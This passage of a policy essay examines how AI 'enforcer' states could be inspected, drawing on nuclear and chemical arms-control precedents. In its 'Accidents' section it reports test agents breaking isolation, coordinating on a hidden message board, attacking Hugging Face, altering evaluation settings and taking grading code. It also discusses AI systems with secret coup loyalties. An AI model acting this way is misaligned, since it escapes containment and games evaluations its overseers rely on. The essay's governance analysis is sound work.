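A warning would still have some use, since other enforcers could respond and non-holders could stop cooperating or start building agents of their own. But they might not have time. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that cooperation between states usually depends on the threat of retaliation, and that with sufficiently advanced AI a single violation might make retaliation impossible. This problem would be at least as bad in a regime without inspection, which would depend on the same threat and have less warning.

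NPT+ has other weaknesses, which its proponents acknowledge. It would divide the world into haves and have-nots, which they think is probably unavoidable. Powerful states have reasons to supply friends with the technology or to ignore their violations. The model also works best if taking extra risks becomes less rewarding as the technology improves, as happened with nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could survive a first strike and retaliate, another warhead added little, and they were able to agree on limits in the START treaties. If every advance in AI still rewards taking more risk, reducing the number of states that take those risks may only delay a disaster.

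Emery‑Xu and colleagues think a non-proliferation regime may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, but they conclude that it is too soon to say which of NPT+, verifiable limits or an international monopoly is most feasible. They also suggest that verifiable limits would be easiest to agree before any country has a large lead or capabilities it wants to hide. This is a problem for anyone who would exempt enforcers now and hope to add inspection later, because by then the enforcers would have more to hide and less reason to agree.

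### Whether AI can have an NPT at all

Some critics reject the nuclear model altogether. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Anyone who wants a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can achieve more with the same hardware.

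The commentary adds that AI is useful for almost everything, and that a country whose AI is slightly worse than its rival's is only slightly worse off, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The commentary therefore recommends building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which help manage technologies that are already widely available.

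If this is right, exempting enforcers from inspection would persuade the great powers to sign a treaty that could not work. Emery‑Xu and colleagues partly agree, saying that if the chips on which ordinary economies depend are good enough for advanced AI, a regime that restricts access to chips will be "difficult or impossible to construct". The AI Frontiers commentary also concedes that superintelligence could give whoever built it a lasting advantage. People who propose enforcers mostly worry about agents of roughly that strength. The criticism therefore weakens the case for NPT-style controls on ordinary AI models more than the case for a regime for much stronger agents, although the enforcers would still have to find something they could withhold.

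Klyman and Piliero also doubt that anyone can keep AI models from spreading, and they would restrict what states do with the technology. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their forces. Rules about behaviour stay relevant as the technology changes.

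A defender of uninspected enforcers could cite these examples, because great powers made both commitments without admitting inspectors to their ships or computers. But a ship's crew can see when a warship comes too close, whereas the victim of a cyber operation may not notice for months and may never be certain who was responsible. An enforcer's agents would do much of their work inside computer networks, where outsiders would find it hardest to check whether the enforcer was keeping a promise of good behaviour.

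### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 gives some idea of how a leading military power responds to limits on its use of AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of them undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

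In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing, saying Claude was not safe for either purpose. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told senior officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to a court order excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and gave the company three days to comply.

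Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. A week later a Pentagon official said the label still applied, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported.

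On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in a Reuters story in the New York Post, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

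The Pentagon refused to accept two written restrictions from an American supplier, even though the supplier could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying them. Whatever the full court decides, the Pentagon would presumably resist foreign inspectors who could check its compliance even more strongly, and Washington might never approve a treaty that required them.

Some evidence points the other way. On the day Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that Reason (2026) reported was "supposedly subject to the very same restrictions". If it was, the Pentagon was willing to accept the restrictions and objected to something else about Anthropic's position.

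The government's supporters have mostly complained about a company having a say in military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in an April post that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

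Neither complaint applies very well to a treaty. A government that agreed to inspection would be binding itself, through officials who answer to its own public, and an inspector who had power only to observe could not shut down a model during an operation. The dispute is also evidence about one administration during a war. It suggests that inspection of enforcers would be hard to negotiate with the United States as it is now, which is a weaker claim than that no great power would ever accept it.

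A government's refusal to accept limits does not show that it can be trusted without them, and non-holders might well see it as a reason to insist on inspection. They would also notice that little of the argument concerned them, because one of the two restrictions protected only Americans and the contract already allowed offensive cyber operations.

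## The case for inspecting enforcers as strictly as everyone else

Non-holders could give three reasons for wanting inspectors in the enforcers' data centres. The first is that a state that inspects others should accept inspection itself. The second is that a state that is the only one with agents can use them against its rivals or its own citizens. The third is that an agent is most likely to go rogue where agents are kept. These reasons call for different inspectors looking at different things, and they are not equally strong, though people tend to treat them as one.

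### Reciprocity

States have made the reciprocity argument about nuclear weapons for decades. A recent example is *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper that the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties submitted to the committee preparing the NPT's 2026 review conference. The Group consists of the treaty's members from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. It wants the weapon states to accept "full-scope safeguards" under an agreement with the IAEA, solely to verify that they meet their obligations under the treaty.

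The agreement would have three aims:

- to ensure that weapon states comply fully with Article I, their promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them
- to provide baseline data on disarmament, and to prevent further diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons
- to hold them to a ban on transferring nuclear equipment, information, material or assistance to states outside the treaty, "without exception".

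The last aim seems to go beyond the treaty's text, since Article III lets members supply such states if safeguards cover what they supply.

Full-scope safeguards follow nuclear material in peaceful use, so in a weapon state they could catch a government taking plutonium from civil fuel to make bombs. They would not show whether it had given an ally a finished warhead, because the warhead would come from a military stockpile that inspectors never see. The same safeguards would therefore check most of what a non-weapon state has promised but only part of what a weapon state has.

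This problem would be worse in a two-tier AI regime, because finding an agent would prove a violation by a non-holder but not by an enforcer. Inspecting enforcers "as strictly as everyone else" can only sensibly mean checking their promises as thoroughly as those of non-holders, even if this takes different methods.

Reciprocity also leaves open how strict the common standard should be. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties insists that nobody turn voluntary confidence-building measures into legal safeguards obligations, which looks like resistance to a compulsory Additional Protocol. It wants the weapon states to meet the standard its own members already accept, without raising it. It also complains about leaks of confidential safeguards information and asks for stronger protection, an argument that any enforcer could cite in its own favor.

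States could satisfy reciprocity by inspecting everybody lightly. President Johnson's 1967 offer partly satisfied it and led to very little inspection. The argument for reciprocity has a practical side, because officials who must admit inspectors at home have a reason to write tolerable rules. But it is mainly about fairness, and it gives non-holders little reason to expect that inspectors will find anything.

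### Abuse of power

The other two arguments concern what could go wrong. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes the danger inside a country. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and may fail if enough of them refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that one person. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could reserve for themselves AI systems with superhuman abilities in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons development, and use them to gain power until they were ready to attempt a coup.

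Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in an established democracy. A two-tier regime would make exclusive access easier, because international law would forbid almost everyone else from having comparable systems.

They want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Only the audits and the oversight resemble inspection. Sharing frontier systems conflicts with the premise of a two-tier regime, that each extra holder is a danger. But an enforcer could give its own legislature, courts and auditors access to its agents without sending a copy abroad.

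Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares a private project to build advanced AI, a national one, and one that the United States would run with its allies. It ranks the national project worst for peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. A rival state could fear that one leader would secretly decide on a surprise attack, which would be harder to arrange if allies and companies had to agree. If the rival could not win the race itself, it would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten coercion, ranging from sanctions to military strikes. If inspection made an agreement credible, it could be in the enforcer's interest too.

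Inspection would probably help rival states more than the enforcer's own citizens. If a faction inside the enforcer were plotting a coup, the government would want an audit as much as anyone. If the government itself were plotting, foreign inspectors might be the only independent people with access, but their mandate would probably cover the enforcer's conduct towards other states, not its domestic politics. The early stages of a coup could also look like ordinary administration, and an AI agent with a secret loyalty triggered only by a particular signal might pass every test the auditors thought to run. Citizens would do better to rely on their own courts and legislature, where those still work.

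The inspection system could be abused as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that centralising AI infrastructure, monitoring training and tracking researchers could all serve an authoritarian government. MIRI's researchers think the present course is worse, because it could give perhaps one to ten people control of a superintelligence. A two-tier regime might combine both dangers, since it would need extensive monitoring of everyone except the enforcers and would leave the enforcers' AI agents under the control of a few people.

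### Accidents

If a two-tier regime worked, only enforcers would have powerful agents, so any agent that escaped control would almost certainly be one of theirs.

An incident in July 2026 shows how this might happen. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many AI agents, which were meant to be isolated, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers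 on 19 July. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI had every incentive to control its own agents, yet the break-in it called a "warning shot" still happened. The fact that enforcers have the same incentive is therefore not enough reason to exempt them from inspection.

An outside inspector could have predicted some of this. The simplest check would have been to test the isolation by trying to pass a message between agents' workspaces or reach an outside website. This requires no copy of the model and no judgement about the agents' goals. An inspector with access to network records might have noticed hundreds of agents posting in the same place. METR could describe the agents' reasoning afterwards, so anyone reading the same records earlier might have found agents discussing the scoring. Predicting that they would target Hugging Face would have been much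 harder.

To catch the problem in time, an annual inspection would have had to take place after the agents found the message board and before they used it to organise an attack. Inspectors who looked only at agents in active service would have missed the episode, because it happened during a test. The altered settings are also a warning, because agents that can interfere with their own evaluation may be able to interfere with the records inspectors read. Inspectors would need logs stored somewhere the agents could not write to.

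### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Permanent inspectors would solve much of the timing problem. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

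Other industries already have on-site inspectors. According to the commentary on MIRI's agreement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. An evaluator who worked in OpenAI's offices every day would have had a much better chance than a visitor of spotting an unauthorised message board.

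The proposal has had a mixed reception. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. But by December, Amodei's proposals had met a chilly response outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This criticism applies more to voluntary restraint than to outside evaluators, though a company that helps write the rules for its inspectors can influence what they look for.

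The larger gap for a two-tier regime is that this would be American legislation for American companies. Evaluators might reduce the risk of an accident, which would benefit everyone, but they would not assure China or Brazil that the US government was using its own agents only for defence. The government could also block a company's training without anyone being able to block its own.

### Drafts that would bind the leading powers

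Several researchers have drafted international rules that would apply to the leading powers themselves. MIRI's agreement is closely related to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT.

| Proposal | Who must admit inspectors | Who sends them | Main exceptions |
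|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | All members, including the US and China | The US and China, with a technical body under a council they control | Either power can veto a challenge inspection; sensitive sites may get lighter checks |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | All members, including the permanent members of the UN Security Council | A new international agency under a 15-seat council | Checks vary with a site's national-security sensitivity |
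| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | States that want large numbers of advanced chips; possibly the US-led project | An international agency, probably without China | Inspection of the US-led project is only a possibility |

The two MIRI texts would ban all members from training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility under continuous on-site verification. These rules make no exception for great powers, so they treat members much more equally than the NPT does.

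The differences lie in who controls the inspectors. Under the agreement, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and either side could refuse. An American laboratory would need a Chinese official's signature. A French one would need both an American and a Chinese signature, while France would have no such power over either country. The agreement's technical body would also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China, a right no other member would have. Under the treaty draft, the agency would keep information about a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation, in which case it would give every member enough information to judge the case.

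Challenge inspections, short-notice visits to suspected sites, show the same difference. The idea in both texts comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member may request one, the host must grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year. The agreement requires consensus on a council whose initial two members are the United States and China, so each could block a visit to its own territory. The treaty draft requires a majority of its 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and could not stop an inspection even if they all voted together. Each could still delay an inspection of its own territory, because the inspected country must approve the team.

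MIRI's researchers say the agreement's structure reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and Washington and Beijing may well find it easier to accept. It would give the two governments considerable assurance about each other, but other members would largely have to trust what they say.

Both texts also allow different checks at sites that matter to national security. The agreement mentions more automated methods and less physical access for foreign inspectors, since armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. Its commentary acknowledges that these differences might hurt the agreement if others see them as unfair. Like the national-security exclusion in the American Additional Protocol, the exception could cover the sites where an enforcer keeps its agents.

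Neither text creates a separate class of enforcers, as a two-tier regime would. Everybody gives up superintelligence, and any member may act against a violator by cyber sabotage, seizing chips or, as a last resort, military force. Inspectors would mostly be looking for prohibited training. According to the agreement's commentary, it is much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new AI system than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Inspecting enforcers would require the second kind of check. The drafts are therefore evidence that people can write equal inspection into a ban that covers everyone, but they do not show that it would work when some states keep what the others have given up.

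They do contain a possible route to such a regime. Each allows exceptions for activities that the head of its technical staff considers safe, with self-driving cars and medical technology among the examples. States that wanted to license defensive agents above the normal limits might try to use these clauses. Under the agreement, either the United States or China could veto an exception. Under the treaty draft, an exception needs two-thirds of the council, or ten votes, so the five permanent members would have to persuade at least five others. Non-holders on the council could demand strict inspection in exchange for their votes.

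Belfield's plan is less equal. An International AI Agency would have to find a state compliant with its standards before that state could import large numbers of state-of-the-art chips. Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, perhaps to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, because of hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agency could oversee the US-led project and the organisations licensed to run its models, and the project could one day become the main site for inspections that reassure adversaries. But the plan does not make the project's existence conditional on such oversight or inspections.

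Under this plan, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which dominate the supply chain, can withhold chips from a country that refuses inspection, but that country has little to withhold in return. Belfield acknowledges that people may criticise the agreement, as they do the NPT, for creating an unfair divide, and that big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

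### Monitoring that outsiders can check

Even with fair voting rules, a small state would depend on reports from inspectors and equipment it could not examine. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann suggested making the monitoring system itself open. They were writing mainly about weapons made with future nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom. Small laboratories could make such weapons, so monitoring would have to be far more pervasive than it is for nuclear weapons.

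Peterson and colleagues describe three styles of monitoring. Traditional surveillance from above tends to lead to abuse. If the people under surveillance can also watch the authorities, they can restrain abuse, but everyone loses privacy. The third style, which they prefer, is a decentralised, automated network that shows nothing to any human unless it detects something on a list agreed in advance. The parts of the network would watch one another and act against any that malfunctioned. Its designers would work in the open, because Peterson and colleagues think the public would not trust it otherwise.

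An early example of selective monitoring is ThinThread, a programme that William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, and analysts could read a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. The example supports the idea that monitoring can be selective, but it also shows how easily an operator without outside oversight can remove the safeguards.

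The proposal is useful for AI enforcers because the monitoring can be open even if the agents are secret. Enforcers could publish the inspection software and the list of events that trigger a report, and a non-holder's engineers could study both. The engineers would still need proof that the enforcer was running the published version on every relevant machine.

Peterson and colleagues also warn that whoever finished such a defence first might attack before the others had theirs, and that fear of this could give even peaceful states a reason to strike first. They admit they cannot solve this problem, but recommend that everyone deploy the system simultaneously. In a two-tier regime, this might mean installing monitors at every enforcer before any of them switched on its agents.

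### Unequal possession

Even if inspectors could check an enforcer as thoroughly as anyone else, the enforcer would still have agents and the non-holder would not. If the police search two neighbours' houses equally often but let only one of them own a gun, the neighbours are not treated equally.

The Non-Aligned countries argue in their paper that work against proliferation must go along with disarmament, and they ask the weapon states to place material they no longer need for military purposes under permanent international verification. They want inspection partly to measure progress towards a world where nobody has the weapons. Inspection without that progress would give them much less than they asked for. It might even entrench the inequality, because an enforcer with ten years of clean reports could argue that it had earned the right to keep its agents forever.

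This objection is correct about equality, but it is a poor reason to leave enforcers uninspected. Without inspection, non-holders would face the same inequality and know less about it. The objection better supports attaching further conditions to the enforcers' position. An enforcer caught misusing an agent could have to give it up, as a non-holder caught with one presumably would. Otherwise enforcers would face the same inspections as non-holders but lighter penalties. The enforcers' position could also have a time limit. MIRI's agreement would last until the world had, among other things, a strong record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An enforcer's licence could similarly lapse unless other states renewed it.

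But giving up the agents would be hard to verify, because an enforcer that deleted one in front of inspectors might have kept a copy.

Inspecting enforcers only as strictly as everyone else may also be too lenient. An enforcer could do more damage than a non-holder, through malice or by accident, and would have made more promises to check. Non-holders could reasonably demand resident inspectors at an enforcer's data centres, even if they received only occasional visits themselves. They would have to secure these terms before giving up their own chance of building agents, because they would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

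## The case for enforcers inspecting one another

Suppose non-holders got the strict inspections they wanted, and an inspector reported that an enforcer had used its agents to break into a neighbour's power grid. The neighbour would have no agents of its own, so it could do little except take the report to another enforcer.

This is the main argument for a middle position, in which enforcers inspect one another and outsiders check only some functions, if any. Outsiders might test whether an enforcer had isolated its agents properly or secured its copies against theft, since neither test requires knowing what the agents do. Other enforcers would check whether it was using the agents only for defence, because they would have to respond if it wasn't.

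Peers would have other advantages as inspectors. Their engineers would know where to look because they had built similar agents. Inspectors would be unlikely to spread a dangerous capability by learning about it, because their country would already have it. They would also search hard, since their own country might be the next target. But they would be just as keen to copy anything that put the other side ahead, and they would look mainly for threats to their own country.

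An enforcer might let its rivals inspect it to avoid being sabotaged. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals will sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that this threat gives them the leverage to demand inspections. A government that refused would leave its rivals to decide from espionage alone whether to attack. The paper compares such inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over members' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments.

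The claim that only another enforcer can act is slightly too strong. Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex and did considerable damage to Russia's AI programme. Ukraine is not a leading AI power, but it was already at war with Russia. A non-holder could damage an enforcer's computers if it were prepared for the consequences, though few would be.

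### Eighteen visits a year

American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's nuclear forces for most of the time between 1988 and 2020. The last treaty allowing these visits, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* describes the treaty's verification regime as "remarkable and highly intrusive".

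Twice a year, each country gave the other data on its forces, and it notified the other of changes. Each could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year to check the data. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring, and a joint commission on compliance had to meet at least twice a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that the negotiators even agreed inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape".

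The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains how inspectors counted warheads. They chose one missile at short notice. In a simple form of managed access, the host could cover the missile's warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

This works because cheating on a useful scale is hard to hide from random checks. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. A single random count would have only a 10% chance of exposing it, but ten counts would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). US officials say both countries had met the treaty's limits by 2018 and then stayed within them, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

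Enforcers could copy New START's data exchanges and notifications fairly easily, but its random checks would be less reliable for AI agents. An operator could change an agent's instructions in seconds, whereas a crew can't unload a missile while inspectors approach. The treaty also limited only the number of weapons, and counting an enforcer's agents would not reveal how it used them.

The treaty's inspections also depended on the two countries' other disputes. The pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020 and they never resumed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts how President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in early 2023. He demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine before Russia would return, and said France and Britain would have to join future arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and missile-test recordings,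 and the United States did the same in response.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Four months earlier, Putin had proposed that both sides respect its main limits for another year. President Trump did not take up the offer, and American officials said they wanted talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

A dispute about Ukraine therefore ended inspections of missiles that had little to do with Ukraine. If only enforcers inspected one another's agents, a similar dispute could end all inspection of them, probably during the kind of crisis when other countries would most want to know what the agents were doing.

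Inspection between enforcers also requires them to stay roughly equal. Mahmood argues that rivals have made strategic arms agreements only when they were roughly equal, or when the weaker one had concluded that it could not catch up. By some estimates he cites, American AI laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and US policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating. An enforcer that far ahead would have less to fear from the others, and so less reason to admit their inspectors.

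### Why chemical weapons were different

Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, put the heaviest inspection on the countries that had the weapons. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked the stores and stayed on site while the destruction plants were running. By default, the convention also made the owners pay for these inspections. States with no stockpiles mostly faced occasional visits to their chemical plants.

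In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons and to inspect each other as they did so. The agreement never took effect, so the OPCW did the inspections instead. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

Great powers accepted these terms partly because their possession of the weapons was temporary. Every shell they destroyed brought the end of the inspections closer. Their armed forces had other weapons that they preferred, and the secrets of an obsolete shell were worth little. The inspectors' task was also relatively simple, since they could watch a weapon being destroyed and cross it off a list.

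An enforcer would keep its agents as long as the regime lasted and would presumably keep improving them, so its inspection burden would never shrink and its secrets would stay valuable. The convention shows that great powers will sometimes accept heavier inspection than small ones, but they accepted it only for weapons they had agreed to give up.

Even then, inspectors could only watch the destruction of weapons they knew about. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and the OPCW later found that it had not declared everything. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

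### What happens when an enforcer is caught

If peers catch an enforcer misusing an agent, they could refer the case to an international body, as the IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council. The council's five permanent members are the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, and each has a veto. In November 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the international inquiry that had just blamed its ally Syria for a sarin attack. A similar body for AI would let an enforcer block action against itself or an ally.

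The remedy is to bar the accused from voting. The UN Charter already does this when the Security Council votes on settling a dispute peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Enforcers would help write the rules of any new body, and would want a veto for the same reasons the great powers wanted one in 1945. Even a body without vetoes would need someone to carry out its decisions, usually the other enforcers.

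Those enforcers could instead retaliate on their own. The mildest response is to stop following the same rule, as the United States did when it stopped sending Russia data under New START. This requires no vote, but it leaves everybody knowing less, including non-holders who did nothing wrong. An enforcer could also use its own agents to attack the violator's networks. The strongest AI systems in the world would then be fighting one another, quite possibly on third countries' computers.

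#### Sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues have worked out the most detailed version of deterrence by attack, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They describe a ladder of responses to a dangerous project. Rivals would first spy on it, then covertly degrade its training runs or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then bomb them, and finally widen the conflict. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They want each side to know the ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and they recommend building data centres far from cities.

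They argue that this deterrent already exists and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, because large AI projects are hard to protect. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues is meant to stop a rival from building a dominant AI, not to punish an enforcer that already has one. Ruining a training run does nothing to an agent that has finished training. The enforcer could keep copies in several places, and an attacker would have to find them all. The deterrent also works only if data centres remain vulnerable, so the proposal recommends that rivals agree not to fortify theirs, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. But enforcers would keep agents because the agents were good at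 defence, and the better they were, the less any enforcer would need to fear sabotage by its peers.

Sabotage also looks much like the offence. If an enforcer broke into a rival's data centre, it would say it was disabling an agent the rival had misused, the rival would say it was under attack, and both might believe what they said. Inspection could also help the attacker choose its targets, and the strikes on inspected nuclear sites in Iran have made that worry harder to dismiss.

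A joint off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention only briefly, would be gentler. Enforcers would have to install it before any dispute and prove that nobody had disconnected it. Armed forces would probably be reluctant to accept it, since the Pentagon's defenders in the Anthropic case already worried about a model shutting down during an operation.

#### Chips and status

Cutting off an enforcer's supply of advanced chips is less violent, but it works only if the supplying countries agree and the accused is not one of them. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to act together to cut off the United States, which most of them rely on for protection. The effect would be slow against any country, because the chips it already had would keep running.

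China shows another limit of threatening to withhold chips. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Mahmood puts China's output of AI computing power at about 4% of America's, and says that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that it smuggles in or uses remotely. Withholding chips would therefore hurt China for now, but Washington already withholds its best ones to stay ahead, so it has less left to withhold as a punishment.

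The last possibility is to take away the violator's status as an enforcer. The OPCW's members did something similar in April 2021, when they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia objected but had no veto there. The suspension did Syria very little harm. Expulsion would in theory be a severe penalty for an AI enforcer, but the enforcer could secretly copy its agents before surrendering them. Its peers would also gain from its removal, so they would have a motive to exaggerate the charges. If there were only two enforcers, expelling one would give the other a monopoly.

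Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a way to act without first having to prove guilt. Governments would agree in advance to slow or stop specified development work when certain warning signs appeared, such as AI systems making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations or developers losing sight of what the systems are doing. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, but that it's enough to make cheating so easy to detect and so damaging to the cheater that compliance is the sensible choice. An automatic pause might prevent some accidents, but it would do less about an enforcer that fully controlled its agents and used them to spy.

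Most of these penalties are more credible when there are several enforcers of similar strength. Three could outvote a fourth, share the burden of confronting it, and carry on without it. But more enforcers would also mean more places an agent could escape from.

### Whether peers would tell anyone

Non-holders' more basic complaint is that the enforcers might protect one another. Two enforcers that both spied on smaller countries would have little reason to expose each other. They could leave such spying out of what their inspectors checked, without needing a secret pact. Even during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow cooperated on the NPT's safeguards article, which kept inspectors out of both countries. An enforcer that discovered a violation might also keep quiet and use it as leverage. If inspectors reported nothing, a non-holder couldn't tell whether they had found no violations or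 had agreed to hide them.

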